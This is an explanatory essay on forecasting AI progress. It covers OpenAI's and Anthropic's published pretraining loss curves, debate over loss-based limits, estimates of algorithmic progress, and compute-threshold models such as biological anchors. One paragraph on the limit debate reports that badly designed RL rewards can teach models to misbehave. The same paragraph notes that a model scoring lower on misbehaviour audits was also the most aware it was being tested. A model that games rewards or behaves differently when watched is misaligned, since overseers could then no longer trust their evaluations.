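Measuring pretraining loss doesn't require ever harder questions, because a model can always get better at predicting some text. Companies kept their loss figures secret until November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity is another way to express loss. A loss of 0.91 is a perplexity of e^0.91, or about 2.5, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens.

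OpenAI's chart plots the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, before any reinforcement learning, on held-out code from the company's codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data and finds that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had nearly the same loss. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them must have come from later training and from reasoning. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the faster fall since February 2026 as evidence that pretraining still has room to improve.

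The bend may reflect OpenAI catching up after a delay. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems around March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep part of the curve shouldn't last.

Anthropic's curve gives this some support. Kaplan published it in December 2026, and the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 lists the values in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. It then fell to 0.225 by November 2026 for an unreleased internal model, or 0.043 a year. Anthropic's pace doubled, while OpenAI's rose sevenfold. If every company had found much better training methods at the same time, both curves should have bent sharply.

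The data have other weaknesses. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for the change. The held-out dataset is small. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that newer models do better partly because their training includes more code. To check for this kind of effect, Ivanov measured the loss of 19 models with published weights on web text, code and miscellaneous data, and got nearly the same results with each kind of data.

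### How loss compares with the index

The two companies measure loss on different data and in different units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. Within each company, the figures that 机器之心 gives allow a direct comparison of loss with AECI:

| Model | Release or evaluation | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
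| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | by November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Lower loss and higher scores go together over two years, but over shorter periods they can be unrelated. From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose 22 points while loss hardly changed. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to RL. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal set-up and OpenAI's in the public one, so the table may understate OpenAI's scores relative to Claude's.

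Ivanov estimated how much capability rises without any change in loss. He fitted a formula to the ECI scores of his 19 reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, using the pretrained model's loss and the release date as inputs. At constant loss, scores rose 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best score among open-weight models rose 13.3 points a year over the same period, so roughly half of the progress would remain if pretraining stopped improving. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies to closed models. OpenAI's early reasoning models gained much more at constant loss, about 24 points a year between GPT-4o and o3.

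In 2026 the mismatch reversed. OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster, but its ECI scores showed no comparable break. Neither did its scores on MCI, METR's own index, which METR used in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR has since hypothesized that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, as Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A benchmark score, unlike loss, also depends on how much the model gains from writing out a long chain of reasoning. A newer model might start from better predictions and gain less from that reasoning. METR describes its note as less thoroughly reviewed than its usual reports.

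### The argument over using loss as a limit

Pachocki published OpenAI's figures to support a proposal that AI companies agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and that each promise not to pass a limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. He argued for loss because it reflects a wide range of abilities in one number and doesn't saturate as benchmarks do. Companies can also measure it before RL begins, and it may give early warning of abilities nobody has tested for.

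Kaplan accepts that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he objects to using it as a limit, mainly because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. A limit between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan thinks a given loss indicates roughly the least a model can do, but not the most.

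A company could also easily raise a model's loss on purpose without harming the finished product, by changing how it winds down the learning rate at the end of pretraining or by adding a second training objective. Customers don't pay for low loss, so the company would lose almost nothing. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable. To lower a model's ECI, by contrast, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

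Kaplan still worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller models with much heavier RL, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave. In Anthropic's automated audits, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19 for misbehaviour and the much stronger Fable 5.2 scored 2.67 (lower is better). He calls this evidence preliminary because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested.

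The objections about RL and gaming matter to forecasters even if no limit is ever agreed. A loss curve can't show a jump like the one from GPT-4o to o3, and if companies do adopt a limit, they'll have a reason to keep their reported losses high. Reported loss could then stop falling while capability keeps rising. The ECI is biased towards overstating capability, because companies want high scores and may train for the kinds of task that benchmarks contain.

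### Neither scale has a known finish line

Nobody knows what ECI score an Automated Coder would have, because no model has reached that milestone yet. If it requires a score of 190, growth of 16.6 points a year from Fable 5.2's 174 would reach it around November 2027. If it requires 250, the date is mid-2031. Each extra ten points adds about seven months. The benchmarks behind the index also consist of tasks that someone can set and grade, which are only part of what an Automated Coder or a Superhuman AI Researcher would have to do.

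Ho and colleagues made their scale somewhat more concrete by comparing it with METR's time horizons. A linear fit between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon had an R² of 0.85 and implies that the time horizon doubles about every 4.5 ECI points. A forecaster who uses this conversion still has to decide what time horizon an Automated Coder needs.

Loss has the same problem, and its recent trend is harder to extend. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki wrote that a model with a loss of about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and that he expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. OpenAI's best internal model had a loss of 0.732 in November 2026. If loss keeps falling at the pace since February, it would reach 0.70 in early 2027 and 0.68 about six weeks later. At the earlier pace,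 it would reach 0.70 in 2028 and 0.68 in 2029. No scaling law predicts that new abilities should appear at 0.70. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's comment on OpenAI's chart that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would come at which loss.

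## How much comes from better algorithms

Forecasters estimate algorithmic progress by measuring how much AI capability grew, subtracting what extra training compute explains, and crediting the rest to better methods. That remainder also includes the effects of anything not measured separately, such as better training data, and any errors in the compute figures. Economists estimate productivity growth in a similar way, by subtracting the part of a country's output growth that extra workers and machines explain.

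### From two models to a yearly rate

Suppose capability depends only on effective compute, which is efficiency Q multiplied by training compute C. Two equally capable models then have the same effective compute:

Q₁ × C₁ = Q₂ × C₂

Efficiency grew by a factor of Q₂/Q₁ = C₁/C₂. If the models are t years apart, the growth per year is:

g = (C₁/C₂)^(1/t)

For example, suppose a 2024 model took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and a 2026 model with the same score took 10²⁴. Efficiency grew 36-fold in two years, or 6x a year. But if the newer model took only a quarter of the compute that outsiders assumed, efficiency grew 144-fold, or 12x a year. An error of that size is realistic, since Nesov cut his compute estimate for Anthropic's Opus 4 models by about a factor of four.

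Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the compute needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5x a year.

### The main estimates

Few pairs of models match exactly, so researchers usually fit a formula to many models at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and their losses on standard collections of text. They started from the Chinchilla formula and let each parameter and each token become more effective every year:

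L = A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β

N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year a model came out, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the fitted rates. The team left out the floor E because they couldn't estimate it precisely from their data and including it didn't change the result. Compute is proportional to N × D, so improvements in the effectiveness of parameters and data multiply. If parameters became twice as effective every 24 months and data every 12 months, effective compute would double every 8 months, because 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8.

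The fit implies that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold drop each year. Growth in compute still contributed more to the improvement over those years than better algorithms did.

Later estimates mostly use benchmark scores. Ho and colleagues used the combined index behind the ECI to get their 2025 figure of 6x a year. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* (Scher, 2025) instead measures how fast the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability falls. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker fitted another statistical model the same year. Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 and 2025 papers, reviewed all these estimates for Epoch AI in 2026 and gave his own best guess, which also covers training after pretraining.

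| Method | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on fixed texts, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7x | 1.8x to 6.3x (95%) |
| Benchmark index, main method | 6x | 2x to 50x (95%, across model families) |
| Benchmark index, simple regression | 20x | 7x to 40x (95%) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model | 3x | 2x to 40x (95%) |
| Scher's overall guess | 20x | 2x to 200x (80%) |
| Anson Ho's best guess, 2026 | 10x | 2x to 50x (80%) |

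If training compute grows 4x a year, Anson Ho's range means effective compute grows 8x to 200x a year. A milestone that needs 1,000 times today's effective compute would then be 1.3 to 3.3 years away.

The ranges are wide partly because few models have both a known training compute and a comparable score. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed for a given level of performance would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year. The formulas also rely on doubtful assumptions. The 2024 paper assumed that all companies had equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill has argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

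Scher's high figure also measures something different from the others. A commenter on his post objected that it depends mainly on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Later models could match those two with less compute just by using methods that other companies already had. The figure is therefore useful for predicting how fast competitors catch up, but too high for predicting when the leading company will reach a new milestone.

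### Which innovations produced the gains

Genewein and colleagues attribute the efficiency gains largely to many small improvements that add up. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They ran ablations, removing one innovation at a time and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. The ablations covered activation functions, ways of encoding word order, normalisation methods, learning-rate schedules and optimisers. Most of the innovations reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

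The savings also overlapped. The team compared a modern Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with an LSTM, the type it replaced after 2017. The separate savings multiply to 21.7x, but the Transformer needed only 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM. Published estimates for innovations the team didn't test bring the total to about 76x: 2x for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, 3x for better data and 1.6x for better tokenizers. The 2024 paper's estimate of the total gain from 2012 to 2023 was 22,000x, almost 300 times as large.

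Most of the difference may come from scale. When Gundlach and colleagues trained both types of network at several sizes, the Transformer's advantage was 7.9x at an easy loss target and 29x at a harder one that took more compute to reach. The Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. If the reducible part of the loss falls as C^−p for the older network and C^−q for the Transformer, where C is compute and q is larger than p, the compute saving grows as C^(q/p − 1). The saving therefore keeps growing as companies scale up, even if nobody invents anything else.

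The team extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023:

| Change | Compute saving at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352x |
| Chinchilla's balance of model size and data | 3.7x |
| All innovations whose savings don't depend on scale | 2.6x |
| Total | about 3,360x |

That is 2.1x a year. On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes account for 88% of the total. Neither is easy to repeat, because the first was a new architecture and the second, according to Byrnes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, corrected a single mistake.

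If gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on which algorithm is used as the baseline. For example, in a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last, efficiency relative to LSTMs grows 63% a year, but efficiency relative to ordinary Transformers stays at 2x.

These results rest on small experiments. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the team extrapolated its LSTM results across five orders of magnitude of compute. Researchers have also spent much less effort on scaling LSTMs, so better settings might narrow their gap with Transformers. The 2024 data can't show whether the scaling exponents changed, because versions of the formula in which they did predicted losses about as well as the main version. There is good evidence that some large gains depend on scale, but the 88% figure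 is much less certain.

### What happens if compute stops growing

Scale-dependent gains shrink when training compute grows more slowly. In Gundlach's calculation, compute grows 4.1x a year and the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows 1.63x a year, so the advantage is roughly proportional to C^0.35, where C is training compute. If compute grows 4x a year, this growing advantage alone multiplies measured efficiency by 1.6 each year. If total measured progress is 3x a year, new inventions account for the remaining factor of 1.9.

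Take again a milestone that needs 1,000 times today's effective compute:

| Training compute | Efficiency gains | Growth in effective compute per year | Years to the milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 4x a year | 3x a year | 12x | 2.8 |
| Stops growing | All continue | 3x | 6.3 |
| Stops growing | A quarter smaller | 2.25x | 8.5 |
| Stops growing | Only new inventions continue | 1.9x | 11 |

A forecaster who assumes that the historical rate of 3x would continue even if compute growth stopped could predict a date almost five years too early.

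Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the argument but thinks the effect is small. He guesses that AI companies measure progress by comparing new methods with fairly recent ones. In an example with invented numbers, a company trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, so the company reports a gain of 3.3x. It then tries the 2026 methods with 10²⁵ FLOP and finds that the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the result. The gain at constant compute is 2.5x, a quarter smaller. The third row of the table comes from this result.

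The correction is small because compute only tripled between the two models. In another of Davidson's invented examples, mixture-of-experts reduces the compute needed by 1.1x at 10²⁰ FLOP but by 4x at 10²⁵. An estimate that credits all 4x to the invention would be far too high for a company whose compute is fixed. His argument supports using companies' own recent measurements, but not published estimates that cover a decade of rapid scaling. He asks companies to publish the gain at constant compute, which would show how large the correction should be.

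### Better data

Much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress may be progress in choosing and making training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by combining model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years. They trained small models from scratch, with at most 10¹⁹ FLOP each, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The newest dataset cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold compared with the oldest, while the newest model design cut it only 3.7-fold.

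Changing both together gave 1.57x a year, or about 15x over the six years. Multiplying the two separate gains would give 44x, so here too the improvements overlapped.

The oldest dataset held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. Newer ones draw on the whole web, and their makers train a separate program to pick out text that is likely to improve a model. Patel and Han caution that this filtering may help small models most, since a large model has the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. They also think their measure undervalues better model designs, which often help by preventing very large training runs from failing.

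Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, stresses that developers now choose data to suit the tests. Alibaba's Qwen3 trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, whereas Meta's older Llama 2 trained mostly on ordinary web pages. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 is better than Qwen3 at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008, but benchmarks don't test this. Some of the measured efficiency gain therefore comes from training on the skills that benchmarks do test.

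Estimates of algorithmic progress can also miss compute used to produce training data. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with about 3% of the training compute. Analysts usually count only the small model's compute, which makes this look like an improvement in efficiency of about 30-fold. A company that has to train the teacher first doesn't get that saving, and copying an existing model doesn't in itself produce a more capable one.

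### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning raises a similar problem. Estimates of algorithmic progress based on pretraining loss leave out its benefits, while those based on benchmark scores count them as efficiency gains. The choice of measure matters a great deal for OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had almost the same loss but scored 22 points apart on Anthropic's index.

Cunningham and colleagues, citing Epoch AI's work, say the ECI rises by about 6.5 times the increase in the natural logarithm of effective compute, so a tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 points. If a point on Anthropic's index represents the same increase, the gap between GPT-4o and o3 equals roughly a 30-fold increase in effective compute. Measured by loss, OpenAI's methods made almost no progress in the eleven months between the two models.

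Anson Ho's review cites a smaller estimate for early reasoning models, about 10x on science and mathematics benchmarks. These models also use more compute to answer each question, which training compute doesn't include. An analyst who counts only pretraining compute will also mistake compute used for RL for better efficiency. A company that doubled its training compute by adding RL would seem to have doubled its efficiency, even if the added compute was no more effective than the rest.

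Forecasts also depend on whether RL can keep supplying gains at this rate. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (late 2026) points out that growth in ECI scores roughly doubled once at OpenAI, in 2024, and once at Anthropic, in late 2025. That pattern fits the two companies adopting large-scale RL at different times. If that is the cause, Anthropic's acceleration isn't a sign that progress will keep speeding up. Others attribute Anthropic's acceleration to coding agents that help with AI development.

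### Have algorithms dominated recent progress?

In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, though he still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), his colleague McCandlish also credited much of the recent gain to better algorithms, and said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors.

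Claude Fable 5.2 scored 48 points higher on the ECI in November 2026 than GPT-4 had in March 2023. By the conversion above, that equals a 1,600-fold increase in effective compute. Working out how much of the increase came from better methods requires knowing how much compute each model took to train. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but Anthropic hasn't disclosed the figure for Fable 5.2.

| Assumed compute for Fable 5.2 (FLOP) | Growth in compute since GPT-4 | Growth in efficiency | Efficiency gain per year | Share of progress from methods |
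|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶, Kaplan's ceiling for most 2026 Claude models | 5x | 320x | 4.8x | 78% |
| 3 × 10²⁶, Nesov's higher guess for the first Fable | 15x | 107x | 3.6x | 63% |
| 3.2 × 10²⁷, the trend of 4x a year | 160x | 10x | 1.9x | 31% |

The shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale so that the contributions of compute and methods add up to 100%. Kaplan's claim holds in the first two rows, and the third row doesn't seem to describe Anthropic. The calculation counts better data and RL as methods. It would overstate the contribution of methods if Fable 5.2 learned from a larger model whose compute isn't in the total.

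This is compatible with the 2024 finding that compute contributed more than algorithms. That finding covers 2012 to 2023, when training compute grew enormously, and leaves out RL. Gundlach's explanation is harder to reconcile with Kaplan's figures. If compute grew only fivefold after GPT-4, savings proportional to C^0.35 would have grown only 1.7x, a tiny part of the 320x in the first row. Scale-dependent gains may explain much of the progress up to 2023, but most of Anthropic's progress since then must have other causes, most likely better data and RL. Epoch AI had already favoured better data as the explanation for a year when capabilities improved without much growth in training compute.

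The split between training compute and algorithmic efficiency makes little difference to a forecast as long as both keep growing at their recent pace. In all three rows, effective compute grows about 7.5x a year, which would reach the 1,000-fold milestone in 3.4 years. If training compute stopped growing and efficiency kept its pace, the milestone would be 4.4 years away using the first row's figures and 11 years away using the third's.

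## Theoretical models that set a compute threshold

Several theoretical models estimate how much effective compute it takes to reach a milestone, which scaling laws don't show. They either compare AI with the brain or calculate how well an AI system would have to imitate people.

According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec used the brain's operations per second to predict in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, then moved the date to 2040 in 1999. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same method in about 2000, and both predicted the late 2020s. The method estimates the compute needed to run a mind, not to train one.

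### Biological anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Cotra (2020) estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. By "transformative" she meant something like raising world economic growth from 3% a year to 30%.

Her main estimates start from a brain that does about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. She assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much, and that it would have roughly 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, because existing networks keep a fairly steady ratio of computation to parameters. Training compute is then:

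training compute = F × H × KP^α

F is the compute the model uses to do the thinking a person does in one second (a "subjective second"). H, the effective horizon, is how many subjective seconds of work it takes to get one useful piece of feedback. KP^α is the number of training examples, which grows a little more slowly than the number of parameters P (α is about 0.8). With a horizon of 32 subjective seconds, Cotra's median is about 10¹⁶ × 32 × (3 × 10¹³) ≈ 10³¹ FLOP.

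Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback at once, but one that has to learn new skills over months might need examples that each last months. So she split the brain-sized network into three anchors with short, medium and long horizons, and added three more:

- **Lifetime.** A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 32 years does 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, partly because AI needs far more data than a child. GPT-3 had already read about a hundred lifetimes' worth of text.
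- **Genome.** The model runs on as much compute as a brain-sized network but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, 7.5 × 10⁸. Each training example lasts years.
- **Evolution.** Cotra treated the average ancestor as a nematode worm doing 10⁴ FLOP per second. A population of 10²¹ such animals over 10¹⁶ seconds does 10⁴¹ FLOP.

| Anchor | Median training compute (FLOP, 2020 methods) | Weight |
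|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of hours to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of months to years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor | none given | 10% |

The lifetime median is 10²⁸ rather than 10²⁷ because Cotra gave less weight to amounts of compute that companies could already afford. She reasoned that if 10²⁴ FLOP were enough, some company would already have trained a transformative model. For the last row, she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century.

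She then projected when someone could afford each amount, using the price of computing, algorithmic progress and willingness to spend. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that she spent relatively little time on these three inputs. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) reports her result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

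In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her own median for transformative AI to about 2040, with a 15% probability by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative and come to see short-horizon training as more promising, and AI had progressed faster than she expected.

### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI's Direct Approach starts from the scaling law rather than from a comparison with the brain. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) argue that if an expert can't tell a model's work from a human's, the model must be at least as competent as the human. They then calculate how low the model's loss must be for the expert to be unable to tell them apart.

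The difference between a model's loss and the floor, L − E, measures how far the model's predictions are from the true pattern of human text. It is also roughly the evidence that each token gives to an ideal judge, who knows both patterns exactly. The judge starts at even odds, adds up the evidence token by token, and stops at a chosen confidence c. The average length of text the judge needs is:

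k = s × (2c − 1) × ln(c/(1 − c)) / (L − E)

The slowdown factor s is how many times more text a human judge needs than an ideal judge. At 90% confidence, s is multiplied by 0.8 × ln 9 ≈ 1.76 before the division.

Chinchilla's loss was 0.157 above the minimum in the refitted scaling law, so an ideal judge would need about 11 tokens (1.76/0.157) to tell its writing from human text. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* uses a median slowdown of 53, meaning a human expert would need 53 times as many tokens, or about 600, which is roughly a page.

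Epoch AI's criterion for transformative AI is that the judge needs roughly the length of a scientific paper to reach a verdict. The middle of its range is about 21,000 tokens, which requires a loss within 53 × 1.76/21,000 = 0.0044 of the floor, 35 times closer than Chinchilla's. Under the refitted scaling law, reaching that loss takes about 3 × 10³² FLOP and 2 × 10¹⁶ tokens, over 40 times Epoch AI's estimate of the text on the indexed web. Hoffmann's original constants give 6 × 10³⁴ FLOP, about 200 times as much compute. The gap is this large because the calculation extrapolates the two fits across nine orders of magnitude or more.

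The compute estimate depends even more on the inputs than on the fit. Halving L − E doubles the text a judge needs and, under the refitted law, requires about 50 times the compute. Epoch AI's 80% range for the required length is 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, which alone changes the estimate by a factor of more than 10¹¹. Epoch AI took its figures for both length and slowdown from an internal poll. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed measuring the slowdown by having people try to tell model text from human text.

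Even with perfect inputs, the method gives only an upper bound, because a model may become good enough at a task long before its work is indistinguishable from a human's. A Go program, for example, can play superbly in a style no one would mistake for human play. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, described the method as a conditional forecast of an upper bound and thought the paper should have made this clearer. To turn the bound into a central estimate, Epoch AI moved the whole distribution two-sevenths of the way towards 10²⁵ FLOP on a logarithmic scale. In the example above, this lowers 3 × 10³² FLOP to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

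Epoch AI added projections for spending, hardware and algorithms, and got a median date of 2029. It gave a 57% chance by 2030, but its 90th percentile was 2084.

A commenter on *A proposed method for forecasting AI* objected that important papers go beyond all earlier ones, so a model that matches typical papers might only rehash what is known. A judge with enough time and tools could in principle catch this by checking the results. That judge would have a much lower slowdown factor than 53, so the model would need far more compute to keep the judge from distinguishing its text from a human's for 21,000 tokens. With a factor of 10, it would need about 10,000 times as much by the refitted law. As Epoch AI acknowledges, the scaling law also comes from models trained on internet data rather than scientific data, so it can't show how much compute original research takes, which seriously limits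 its use in forecasting when a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive.

### What Davidson added

In Cotra's model, AI has no effect on AI research before the threshold. Tom Davidson dropped this assumption in a 2023 report, also for Open Philanthropy, which he summarised in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*. His median estimate was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks as well as a professional would require 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 methods. He thought AI able to do 20% of those tasks, weighted by economic value, would need 10,000 times less effective compute, or about 10³² FLOP.

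He had evidence for both a narrower and a wider gap. Humans have only about three times as many synapses as chimpanzees, and a model three times as large needs about ten times the training compute. That suggests a narrow gap, if chimpanzees could not do even 20% of human work. But machines often do some tasks long before others, which suggests a wider one. People have automated perhaps 80% of the cognitive work of 1700 with methods that were nowhere near able to do the rest.

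As AI crosses the gap, it speeds up its own development. If AI does 20% of research tasks instantly, people have 80% of the work left, and research goes 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as fast. Davidson's figures were about 1.3x at 20% and 1.8x at 40%. In his simulations, this feedback cut the time from 20% to 100% by a factor of about 2.5. Without feedback, effective compute growing 12x a year takes 3.7 years to grow 10,000-fold, and the same reduction would shorten that to about a year and a half.

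If the 100% threshold stays fixed, a wider gap makes full automation arrive sooner, because AI starts helping with research earlier. In Davidson's model, shortening the time taken to cross the gap by two years delayed full automation by three years.

He also replaced fixed growth rates with a model in which hardware and algorithms improve as research spending rises, though each further improvement is harder to find. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reports that these changes moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

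### Moving the threshold by three orders of magnitude

The November 2026 score of Claude Fable 5.2, the best public model, corresponds to about 1,600 times GPT-4's effective compute, or 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP with GPT-4's methods. Crox (2025) reran Davidson's model in *Takeoff speeds update* with a threshold of 2 × 10³² FLOP, measured with 2022 methods, which are close enough to GPT-4's for the two figures to be compared. The table starts from Claude Fable 5.2's level and lowers and raises the threshold by a factor of 1,000 to show how much it matters.

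| Threshold (FLOP) | Growth of 3.6x a year | Growth of 7.5x a year | Growth of 12x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁹ | 2028 | 2027 | 2027 |
| 2 × 10³² | 2033 | 2031 | 2030 |
| 2 × 10³⁵ | 2039 | 2034 | 2033 |

The scores of GPT-4 and Fable 5.2 imply growth of 7.5x a year, while multiplying the usual estimates for compute and algorithms gives 12x. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra and Davidson expected 3.6x, though Crox puts Davidson's original figure at 2.5x.

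Raising the threshold 1,000-fold delays the date by 5.4 years if growth is 3.6x a year and by 2.8 years if it is 12x, so an error in the threshold matters less when growth is fast. The dates in the bottom row assume that growth continues into the 2030s, when companies may no longer be able to pay for it, so a high threshold could delay the date by many more years than the table shows.

### Yudkowsky's objection

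Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to Cotra's report with an essay subtitled "The Trick That Never Works". He argued that the brain's computation is no guide to how much an AI needs, because the two work differently. He also argued that if deep learning could not produce human-level AI until the 2050s, researchers would probably find a better method first, so a date based on today's methods was bound to be too late.

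Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism concerned assumptions the report explicitly did not make. In a separate post on his blog, Cold Takes, he defended the anchors as a way to bound the date rather than pinpoint it. Used this way, the evolution anchor assumes only that researchers can do at least as well as natural selection, which was not directed at producing intelligence. It does not require AI to resemble brains. Cotra gave a 90% probability that the evolution anchor's amount of compute, or less, would be enough.

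This defence works for the ceiling but not for the median, which depends on the weights in the middle of the table. *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors*, a LessWrong essay from 2026, argues that a rough estimate can still be useful when several inputs are each off by a factor of two, since the errors partly cancel, but not when an input has no connection to the answer. Its example is the nematodes, which supply most of the evolution anchor's compute. Averaging six such anchors hides the problem. Astral Codex Ten replies that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days gives nearly the same date on its own. That shows the nematodes had little effect on the date, but it isn't evidence that the brain is the right guide.

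Yudkowsky was right about the direction of the error, since the 2050s now look late. It is less clear whether he was right about the cause. Astral Codex Ten's view is that no new paradigm has arrived and that deep learning succeeded sooner than expected. The LessWrong essay describes reasoning models, which do more computation when answering, as the sort of change he predicted. They are a real change in method, but they are built on pretrained networks that still follow scaling laws, so they look more like an addition to the paradigm than a replacement.

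### The width of the range

Barnett and Besiroglu object that the anchors span over 20 orders of magnitude and offer no intermediate predictions to test. A range that wide seems useless, but their own method has the same problem, because a single input can change its result by a factor of 10¹¹.

The usual reply is that growth is exponential, so a difference of many orders of magnitude in compute becomes a difference of years in the forecast. The evolution median is 10¹³ times the lifetime median, a gap that takes 23 years to cross at 3.6x a year and 12 years at 12x. The forecast can therefore support a statement like "probably within a few decades", but it is too imprecise to separate 2029 from 2035, which is the kind of difference people now argue about.

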